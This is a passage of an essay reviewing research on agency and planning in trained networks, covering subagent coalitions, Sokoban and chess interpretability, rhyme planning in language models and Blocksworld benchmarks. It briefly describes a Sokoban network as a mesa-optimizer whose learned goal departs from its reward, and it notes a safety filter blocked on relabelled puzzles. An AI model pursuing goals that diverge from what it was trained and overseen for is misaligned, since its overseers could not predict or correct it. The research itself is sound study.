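He also reports a remark by Scott Garrabrant, another theorist of agency, that a kidney looks less like an agent than a cell does. If so, agency does not increase at every level of organization, which is a problem for both the gradualist and Ngo. Levin might dispute the example, since a newt's kidney tubules keep their size even when their cells are abnormally large.

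The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms. Some form the float, others the stinging tentacles, and none can survive alone. Wyeth regards even this extreme case as a single agent for most purposes, because its members cooperate so closely that an observer can ignore them. He expects the subagents of any highly optimised agent to become mere components in the same way. Ngo did not answer this point either. Kulveit wants a theory that can describe a larger agent gaining agency by reducing that of its subagents, and the man o' war may be an example. If tight cooperation takes away the members' independence, anyone defending the middle claim has to specify how much independence the members of a robust whole need.

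Wyeth doubts that a more equal coalition would last, because its members might agree to pick a leader at random and obey, and the coalition would then act as a single maximiser. Ngo replied that a random leader is a very bad deal for everyone. The square-root example supports him, since a randomly chosen leader who keeps the whole cake gives each member an average utility of 0.5, while an even split gives each about 0.71. If utility is proportional to the share of cake, both arrangements give 0.5. Ngo concedes that coalitions can collapse into dictatorships, as countries do, but thinks that countries that collapse this way tend to lose out to those that don't.

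Wyeth thinks machine learning practice also favours his side. The best game-playing programs are not combinations of ten separate learners. A random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, often beats a single tree, but he thinks the trees resemble neurons more than factions with values. He also judged that mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, were not worthwhile. That judgement now looks wrong, since DeepSeek-V3 and many other leading language models use the design. Their success still gives Ngo's side little support, because a single training process fits all the experts to a shared objective.

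### What changed afterwards

Wyeth later came to agree partly with Ngo. He began to doubt that Bayesianism is a complete theory of intelligence. Bayesianism holds that an ideal reasoner assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them on evidence. Its usual guarantees assume that the reasoner's hypotheses include the true one, which may never be the case for an agent that is a small part of the world it reasons about. Wyeth now regards Bayesian learning as one of several methods for combining the advice of experts, and sees advantages in methods whose experts cover only part of the world. He remained unconvinced by coalitional agency, and his new view does not require it, since an expert can give advice without wanting anything.

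A later post, *We are confused about agency*, apparently by Wyeth, compares agency to biological life, which has some common principles and many different mechanisms. It predicts no clean theory of agents with limited computing power. A critic, apparently Ngo, replied that the failings of expected utility theory point to a better theory that nobody has found yet. If the post is right, perhaps only some robust agents need subagents.

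### How easily a theory can find subagents

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give coalitions an exact form. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with high probabilities for the outcomes it favours. Subagents P₁ to Pₙ, with weights β₁ to βₙ that add up to 1, combine as follows:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

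Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the formula is a product, a subagent with a substantial weight can nearly veto an outcome by giving it a probability close to zero. A subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. It benefits from the coalition if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution.

Suppose two friends are choosing a restaurant, and both put 70 per cent on Italian. One puts 29.9 per cent on Indian and 0.1 per cent on Thai, and the other swaps those two figures. With equal weights, the pair puts about 95 per cent on Italian, and each friend's expected utility rises from −0.62 to −0.53. Lee and colleagues prove that such mutual gains are possible with three or more outcomes but not with two. For some sets of agents, no choice of weights lets every member gain. If the coalition instead averages its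 members' distributions, which amounts to picking a leader at random, no member can gain unless another loses.

They also prove that any agent of this kind splits into as many different subagents as one likes. This makes the regress harmless, but it also makes subagents very easy to find. For example, if one subagent gives heads 80 per cent and another gives it 20 per cent, then with equal weights both heads and tails get √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 before scaling, so the coalition gives each 50 per cent. Lee and colleagues state that the subagents in their theory need not match any circuit or persona inside a trained model, so their theorems cannot establish that a particular network contains subagents in the sense that matters to the middle claim. Researchers have to look for those in the network's activity.

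## Game-playing networks that learned to plan: Sokoban and chess

Some of the most detailed studies of what happens inside a network concern Sokoban and chess, whose rules are simple enough for researchers to check every step.

In Sokoban, the player walks through a walled grid and pushes boxes until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner can never be moved out. One careless push can make a level impossible to solve, and the mistake may only become obvious many moves later. Pushing each box to the nearest target often fails because the first box may block the others.

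### A network with no planning procedure

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network by trial and error on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid, including the outer wall. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for moving a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for moving a box off a target and a small fraction of a point for every step. Training adjusted the weights to make moves that had led to more points more likely. The training was model-free, so the network had neither an explicit model of the game nor a built-in procedure for trying out moves in advance.

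The network has three layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. When a layer updates a square, it combines that square's numbers with the neighbouring squares' numbers, the current picture of the board, and a summary of the whole grid. Every square uses the same weights. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and the stored numbers carry over to the next move.

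After a billion training steps, the network solved 99 per cent of new Sokoban levels of ordinary difficulty. Two other networks, designed with built-in planning structures, solved 84 and 56 per cent.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They expected a planner to cope with new levels, learn from limited data and do better with more time to compute. When they trained the network on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version, the gap was 33.5 points. Making the larger network wait a few steps at the start raised its success on harder levels by about 5 per cent. These results suggest planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might also produce them.

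### Reading a plan from the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design to settle the matter (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*). They required a planner to form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result. Planning is emergent when a network acquires it without a built-in planning procedure.

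Their main tool was the probe, a simple classifier that reads a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would step onto it again and from which direction, and whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. Each prediction has five possible values, the four directions and "never".

If *g* stands for the 32 numbers at a square, the probe gives answer *k* the score

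scoreₖ = wₖ · g

where wₖ is a list of 32 weights for that answer. The probe multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and chooses the answer with the highest score. With only 160 weights in total, it has little capacity to work out a solution itself. As a check, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the picture of the board instead of the network's activity, and these did far worse.

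When drawn as arrows on the board, the probe's outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive rounds of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. In some levels, an obvious but blocked route appeared first, and a longer one that worked then replaced it. In others, two boxes swapped targets in the plan. These individual examples show that revision happens, but not how often.

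### Changing the plan to see what happens

A probe can show that a network's internal activity contains certain information, but not that the network uses it. An intervention tests for use by changing that activity and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted.

Bush and colleagues intervened by adding the probe's own weights to the activity at a square:

new g = g + wₖ

Adding the vector wₖ to the network's activity raises the score for answer *k* by wₖ · wₖ, which is always positive, so the activity now represents that answer more strongly. The researchers designed 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which a box could take a short or a long path to its target. The network normally chose the short path. The researchers added the vector for "never" at squares on the short path and the vector for the appropriate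 direction at the start of the long one.

The player then took the long path and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 per cent after random changes of similar size. For boxes, the changes succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random ones. These large gaps are good evidence that the arrows guide behaviour.

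The levels were simple, however, and Bush and colleagues had designed them for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested their own copy of the network on standard hard levels, using interventions that set a probe's output to a chosen value. They rated the probes by F1 score, which reaches 100 per cent only if a probe gives no false alarms and misses nothing. The probe for box directions scored 86 per cent, and interventions based on it changed the move as intended in 49 per cent of cases. The probe for the player's directions scored 72 per cent, but interventions based on it worked in only 7 per cent of cases. Judging by the probe scores alone would therefore overestimate how much the network relies on the player's planned path.

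Even the figure for boxes needs interpreting, because the network often resisted changes that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. The figure rose to 83 per cent when Taufeeque and colleagues counted an intervention as successful if it worked for at least one of the three alternative directions without causing such a dead end. When they imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. The network therefore has a modest amount of agency within Sokoban, if agency is defined broadly.

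### Extra time to compute

Bush and colleagues also held the player still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the plans decoded by the probes predicted the player's later actions steadily better. Early in training, extra time began to help reliably only once the probes could decode the plans well, which supports the view that extra time helps by improving the plans.

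In tests by Taufeeque and colleagues, six extra steps let the network solve 6.9 per cent of levels that it had failed before, but made it fail 2.2 per cent that it had solved. Most of the benefit seems to come from levels where the network would otherwise push the first box too early and block the rest. Waiting longer than about 16 steps slightly reduced the gain.

Sometimes the player walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that these circles occur mostly in the first few steps of a level, when the plan is worse than usual for that stage, and that the plan improves faster during them than at comparable moments. Forcing the player to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. The player had apparently learned in training to gain time to compute before a risky push, though nobody had programmed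 it to do so.

### How sums and weights carry out the plan

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced much of the procedure to individual weights. Finding the plan did not require probes, because 59 of the 96 numbers that the three layers store for each square represent future movements directly. One might be high, for example, wherever a box will move right. Taufeeque and colleagues call a set of such numbers across the board a path channel.

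The weights build a route in five steps:

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board mark possible first moves next to the boxes and last moves next to the targets.
2. Other weights copy each mark to the next square in the same direction, so the route grows forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Weaker weights start turns, so a route usually goes straight until something blocks it.
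3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same copying weights spread these back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, each reduces the other, and the stronger one soon wins.
5. A last group of numbers picks out the planned move at the player's own square, and the network makes that move.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the role of the path channels by erasing what they had stored from earlier steps, which cut the share of levels solved by 58 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

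They tested the third step by turning the negative numbers at walls into positive ones. In one level, the planned route then ran through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped the network from erasing a neighbouring part of the plan in 85 per cent of cases for channels that represent distant moves, but in only 49 per cent for channels that represent imminent moves. Negative numbers in the imminent-move channels also have other functions, such as suppressing competing directions.

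This account also bears on a disagreement about whether the network searches, in the sense of comparing several possible plans. Bush and colleagues thought its behaviour strongly resembled a search from both ends. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in this way, because they found no values attached to competing plans. The later paper found competing routes and a mechanism that selects between them, which favours Bush's view.

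The copying weights also contain part of a world model, an internal representation that a system can use to predict the effects of its actions. For instance, they encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right.

Each of these components multiplies and adds numbers, which doesn't require a goal. The strong claim that such parts can never form an agent therefore fails for anyone who accepts a modest, behavioural definition of agency. A defender could point out that the squares all apply the same rule to their surroundings, as did the simulated cells that made a flag. But if that makes the squares agential parts, an ordinary trained network can have them too.

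Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and weights in four more networks that they trained independently, so the result is not an accident of one training run. They still do not know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, and moving the player by a single square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

### Levels unlike those in training

Researchers have tested these networks on several kinds of unfamiliar levels. The results below for larger grids come from the network with its original weights.

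| Change from the training levels | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Seven boxes instead of four | Performance fell by 3.5 per cent | Guez and colleagues |
| Extra boxes, no player on the board, or walls that appear and disappear | Examples of plans that still form or adapt | Bush and colleagues |
| Levels from public collections that fit the original grid | Solved 221 of 486 (45 per cent) | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 |
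| Levels from the same collections with one side longer than ten squares | Solved 38 of 203 (19 per cent) | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 |
| Levels from the same collections with both sides longer than ten squares | Solved 64 of 484 (13 per cent) | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 |
| A long zig-zag corridor | Solved up to 15 × 15 squares, failed from 16 × 16 | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 |
| A level that requires abandoning a long dead end | Solved at 20 × 20 squares, failed at 30 × 30 and 40 × 40 | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 |

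The low success rates on the public collections reflect more than the size of the levels, many of which are also hard for people. In a collection called Sokoban Jr. 1, the network solved 14 of the 19 levels larger than the training grid, but it solved none of the 50 levels in another collection, called Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues also had to replace the network's last stage, which only accepted a ten-by-ten grid. The replacement chose the same move as the original about 78 per cent of the time on levels of medium difficulty, so it may have caused some of the failures.

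The zig-zag corridor is a clearer case of brittleness. A longer corridor needs the same kind of solution, and a person who can solve the smaller version can solve the larger one. But the network fails once the grid reaches 16 squares a side, no matter how much extra time it gets.

The 2025 paper explains why. As a route gets longer, the numbers that represent it fade, and the small training levels never required weights strong enough to maintain a very long route. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares and the dead-end level at 40 by 40 without further training. (The main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.) On much larger levels, the routes faded again.

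The repair did not give any part a goal, so the network's failure on these levels was not due to its parts lacking goals. That counts against the middle claim as an explanation of this failure. But people had to understand the network's weights before they could correct them, whereas the flatworms in barium found their own adjustment. A network that kept learning during use might have found the correction on its own, though nobody tried this.

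### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for planning in a network that was not built for planning research. The network is part of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines it with a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves. They studied the network without the search. It processes a position once and gives every legal move a probability, yet it plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

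Planning played a larger part in the chess network's training than in the Sokoban network's. Programs of this kind play against themselves using tree search, and the network learns to predict the moves that the search selects. Nobody built look-ahead into the network itself, but it learned from a planner's output.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not, since these were the most likely to require look-ahead. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though nothing moves to h4 until later.

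To test this, they made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by adding a piece, so that the change greatly affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker version's. They then used a technique called activation patching, in which they ran the network on the original position but replaced its activity at one square in one layer with the corresponding activity from the altered position.

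In the tenth layer, replacing the activity at the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Doing the same at the most important of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, not counting the altered square and the square of the player's first move, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

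Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the immediate move's square. Setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A reduction of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent.

A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead (the player's own next move after the opponent's reply) with 92 per cent accuracy. This result alone would show only that the network contains the information, but together with the interventions it makes a strong case that the network uses look-ahead in some positions.

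How often the network does so is less clear, because Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles that it had solved. In 83 per cent of these, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

Cruz (2025) extended and complicated this result in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, which reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible move sequences. If Cruz counts each player's turn as a move, as Jenner and colleagues do, this covers three or four moves by each player. The extent of the look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

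*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solution the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails on these puzzles or works normally but is then overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, it is overridden by learned priors, which are the network's general expectations about which moves are good. A network can therefore contain a working method of planning and still act against it. Anyone who saw only the moves would think the network was unable to plan.

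Jenner and colleagues used the normal board and rules. They did not use an opponent to search for the network's weaknesses, though other researchers have done this with Go programs. Their results therefore provide evidence about planning but little about robustness.

### Goals from training and a world with fixed rules

The Sokoban network's goal came from a scoring system that people chose, so by Jaeger's standard the network has no goal of its own, however well it plans. But what it learned does not match the scoring system exactly. Every step loses points, so the network should always take the shorter of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, then altered the network's memory so that each route was two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one. It normally takes short routes because they are completed sooner and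 then suppress the others. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The goal still depends on training, but this small mismatch shows that knowing the scoring system is not enough to know what a network will pursue.

The tests also don't show how the network would respond if actions began to have different effects. They varied the layout of the board, its size and the number of boxes, but a push still moved a box by one square. The network's weights encode that rule and stay fixed after training. If boxes started to slide two squares, the network would presumably keep extending its routes one square at a time. Under Miehling and colleagues' definition, this would seriously limit its agency.

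In Sokoban and chess, the player also sees the whole position, which contains only a few kinds of object. Bush and colleagues report further evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment. Language models need different tests of whether they plan ahead in text, because text has no board to draw arrows on.

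## Planning ahead in language models: rhymes and relabelled puzzles

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks a token and adds it to the text. There are two reasons to expect such a system not to plan.

In the main stage of training, a language model predicts each token of an existing text from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have chosen badly, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, cite this as one possible reason why models are under little pressure to plan.

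The other reason comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. A planning problem may need a lot of search, but a language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the problem is. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that such a system cannot reason in a principled way by itself. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reply that a system with limited planning ability can still plan for simple purposes, as people do when they speak. Writing rhyming verse is one such purpose, since the writer has to reach a suitable word at the end of the line.

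### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and choosing a rhyming word only at the end.

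To find out, they trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. The substitute has 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit". They traced which features had contributed to each word, then tested the result by intervening in the original model.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, so the planned word had influenced more than the ending. The original line contained "like a" because the "rabbit" features had promoted other features that prepare a comparison. Changing the planning features at other positions did not change the last word.

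Lindsey and colleagues also injected two words the model had not planned, "rabbit" and "green", in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem began with moonlight, and its second line originally ended in "night". With "green" injected, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which suits the scene but no longer rhymes. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the injected feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

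The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some, or the model does not always plan. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that the published examples are a biased sample of successes that capture a small fraction of what the model does. The study therefore shows that a language model can plan a line of verse, but not how often it does.

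### The same test in other models

A language model may produce a good rhyme without planning it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They would have called this planning if suppressing an early feature for a later word had changed the next word, removed the later word and changed something between them. No feature met all three conditions. The features for "habit" had an effect only just before the model wrote the word.

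The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which is element 1 in Python. Partway through the command, the model wrote a comma to make room for an instruction containing that 1. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. Across similar tasks, and sometimes from one token to the next, the model switched between planning and improvising.

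Hanna and Ameisen studied whether size affects planning in five Qwen-3 models from Alibaba, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They distinguish forward planning, in which a representation of a later word causes the model to produce it, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words that lead up to it. Completing the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" requires a little of both, because a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an".

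Only the largest model chose "an" reliably, in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. The two smallest always chose "a". The models in between had features for the planned word, but fewer of these features were active when a model failed. Multiplying their activity by five greatly improved the results, so the mechanism was present but too weak.

Couplets were harder, and the largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced its rhyme features with those for another sound, the line ended in the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words before the new ending suited it no better than the original words had, so the model had chosen a rhyme in advance without doing much to prepare for it.

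Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters and came to a more generous conclusion, calling this kind of planning universal, though weaker in the smallest models. Their test removes the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asks the model to fill the gap. In one couplet, the first line ends in "brick" and the second reads "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model tends to restore a word that rhymes with "brick" without seeing "brick", the rest of the second line was probably written to lead to that rhyme. All the models restored rhyming words more often than chance, and steering a model towards a different rhyme changed the restored words accordingly.

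This disagreement is partly about the threshold for planning. Maar and colleagues ask whether a rhyme influences the earlier words in its line at all, whereas Hanna and Ameisen ask whether a line written for a new rhyme suits it better than the old line did. The two teams also changed the models' activity in different ways, and neither result settles how much preparation counts as planning.

Size does not explain everything either. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, and the probes worked better in larger models. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the ending to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, but replacing the activity at the first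 line's last word did change the rhyme. Those models use the activity at that word while they write the second line.

Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for these replacements, so the 63 per cent figure is rough. A model that looks back could still write towards its rhyme, so their result is compatible with that of Maar and colleagues. As in Sokoban, the probes alone would have overestimated what the models use. The same caution applies to *ParaScopes* (2025), which decodes information about upcoming paragraphs from small models without testing whether the models use it.

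How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the computation before a model's first output token mostly concerns the next few tokens when the text follows an artificial grammar, but extends further ahead when the model has to find a path through a network.

As in the Sokoban network, parts without goals together produce a small piece of goal-directed behaviour. The task is easy because a line of verse has to meet only one fixed requirement, at its end. In most planning problems, every step changes which steps are possible next.

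### One puzzle in two vocabularies

Karthik Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues tested such problems with Blocksworld, an old exercise in AI planning. Blocks stand on a table or on each other, and a hand has to rearrange them. According to the summary of the rules in *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It can hold only one block at a time and can take a block only if nothing is on top of it.

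The relabelled version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules and changes the words. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) prints the new vocabulary, in which the hand's actions become "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". Here is a small puzzle in both forms:

| | Ordinary words | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is on A. A and B are on the table. B and C are clear. The hand is empty. | C craves A. Planet A and planet B. Province B and province C. Harmony. |
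| Goal | A is on B. | A craves B. |
| One of the rules | To pick up a block, it must be clear and on the table, and the hand must be empty. The hand then holds the block. | To attack an object, province, planet and harmony must be true. Pain is then true of the object. |
| Solution | Unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B. | Feast C from A, succumb C, attack A, overcome A from B. |

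Each line on the right means the same as the line on its left. *PlanBench* (2022), the collection of tests that includes these puzzles, points out that a standard planning program treats the two versions as identical. It also includes a version that uses random strings of letters and digits instead of misleading words. A system that solves the left version but fails the right one is brittle in the strict sense, because the task is the same.

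However, misleading words can cause problems unrelated to planning. Google's safety filter blocked one of Gemini 1.5 Pro's replies to Mystery Blocksworld after rating it a medium risk for dangerous content. Relabelling the puzzle with random strings avoids this problem.

### From almost no solutions to the level of planning software

The first results were very poor. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether models could find the shortest solution to puzzles relabelled with misleading words. GPT-3 found none in 600 attempts, its successor InstructGPT found 8, and the open model BLOOM found none in 50. When the labels were random strings, GPT-3 found 3 in 600 and InstructGPT found 4. All three models had done better with ordinary words, which suggested that they relied on what the words mean.

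In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested it on 600 puzzles with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. The model solved 97.8 per cent of them in ordinary words, 52.8 per cent with misleading words and 37.3 per cent with random strings. These scores were far better than any earlier model's, but o1-preview still solved only about half as many puzzles, or fewer, when the vocabulary changed. Its score in ordinary words also fell quickly on 110 harder puzzles.

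Failure on longer plans is weaker evidence of brittleness than failure on reworded puzzles, because a longer plan has more steps where a model can make a mistake. If a model has an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, it completes 85 per cent of 16-step plans but only 37 per cent of 100-step plans.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on much longer plans. They created 45 new tasks in each of eight kinds of planning problem, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some solutions of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received every task twice, once with meaningful names and once with random strings in their place, and worked without tools. A separate program checked the finished plans. The last row of the table gives the results for Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won a track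 of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

| System | Blocksworld, meaningful names (of 45) | Blocksworld, random strings (of 45) | All tasks, meaningful names (of 360) | All tasks, random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
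| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |

The effect of the wording shrinks from one generation of models to the next. When random strings replaced the names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41 per cent fewer puzzles, GPT-5 26 per cent fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6 per cent fewer. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with random strings. The models also wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps. A system that never corrected itself would have to get each step right more than 99.6 per cent of the time to complete half of all 200-step plans.

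Gemini 3.1 Pro evidently did not need to recognise a puzzle to cope with the change of names. In its written reasoning, it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other problems from their structure alone, despite the new names, so it might have recalled methods for them from its training. It never recognised the other four. If recall explained the result, the model should have lost far more of its successes on those four. It lost 7 of 141 on them, and 7 of 104 on the problems it recognised.

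The long Blocksworld plans are less impressive than they look. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method works for any number of blocks and needs careful record-keeping but hardly any search. The language models did best on problems with repetitive solutions like this. In Sokoban, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 tasks with meaningful names, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

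These scores also don't measure whether a model can recognise that no plan exists, which is a basic part of planning. Corrêa and colleagues count valid plans, so a model gets no credit for correctly declaring a problem impossible. Language models, unlike many conventional planners, are not guaranteed to find a plan when one exists, so a model's failure to find one is not evidence that there is none.

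Some language models are still sensitive to wording. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld while leaving the rules and shortest solutions unchanged. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5 per cent with no renaming to 40 per cent with everything renamed. The model never refused to answer, but it produced more badly formed and impossible actions. The puzzles had short solutions, so length cannot explain the drop. The paper's introduction cites a finding that leading models solve fewer than 3 per cent of standard planning tasks, but that figure does not describe models like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

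The rhyme and Blocksworld experiments mostly concern different models, so they do not show that any one system both forms a real plan and depends on wording. They do show that a real plan is poor evidence against a dependence on wording. The "rabbit" features guided a line of verse in a language full of familiar patterns, and that mechanism does not imply that the model could keep track of which objects "crave" which in a relabelled puzzle.

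### Where the gains came from

Longer reasoning is part of the explanation, and it partly answers Kambhampati's objection. A model that does a fixed amount of computation per token can still do more computation on some problems than others, because it can write thousands of tokens before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more tokens when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. But longer reasoning does not guarantee useful search. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, the number of reasoning tokens o1-preview used did not track how much search a puzzle required.

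Training is the other part. Corrêa and colleagues think that GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4.1 probably comes from its training on problems that require reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why this might help: when a model learns by trial and error from its own output, planning badly worsens the results it learns from, which doesn't happen when a model only learns to predict existing text. No experiment described above separates the effect of training from that of longer reasoning, since developers train models to make use of longer reasoning.

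Corrêa and colleagues used a checking program only to mark the finished plans, not to help the models produce them. Outside checkers may help weaker models, though. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a pipeline in which several software "agents" work on a formal description of the problem. On four sets of puzzles, including Mystery Blocksworld, the pipeline raised the average score of GPT-5-mini from 76.6 to 91.6 per cent and that of Gemini-2.5-flash from 74.7 to 89.7 per cent.

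Only this improvement might involve agential parts, and only if each software agent counts as having a goal. Even then, the gain could come from the formal description rather than the agents' goals. The newer Gemini-3-flash scored about 97 per cent with or without the pipeline, and its results differed very little across the four sets, so misleading words cannot have lowered its scores much. This single model had become robust to the change of vocabulary, although its weights had no more goals than those of the models that failed. The middle claim is therefore wrong about the cause of this failure.

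These results support the weak claim less than they might seem to. Language models do use far more computing resources to plan. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory, while the conventional planners ran on a single processor core with 8 gibibytes of memory. But the conventional planners also consist entirely of parts without goals, and renaming every object has no effect on them. They need someone to write the problem in a formal language first, while a language model often doesn't. The difference in resources therefore reflects what the two kinds of system have to handle, and is not evidence about whether either would need fewer if its parts had goals.

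## Go programs that beat champions and lose to an odd strategy

The Sokoban network and the language models had to learn to plan, whereas David Wu built a planning procedure into his Go program, KataGo. KataGo plays far better than any person, but it has lost most of its games against an opponent that a beginner can beat.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty.

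### How KataGo chooses a move

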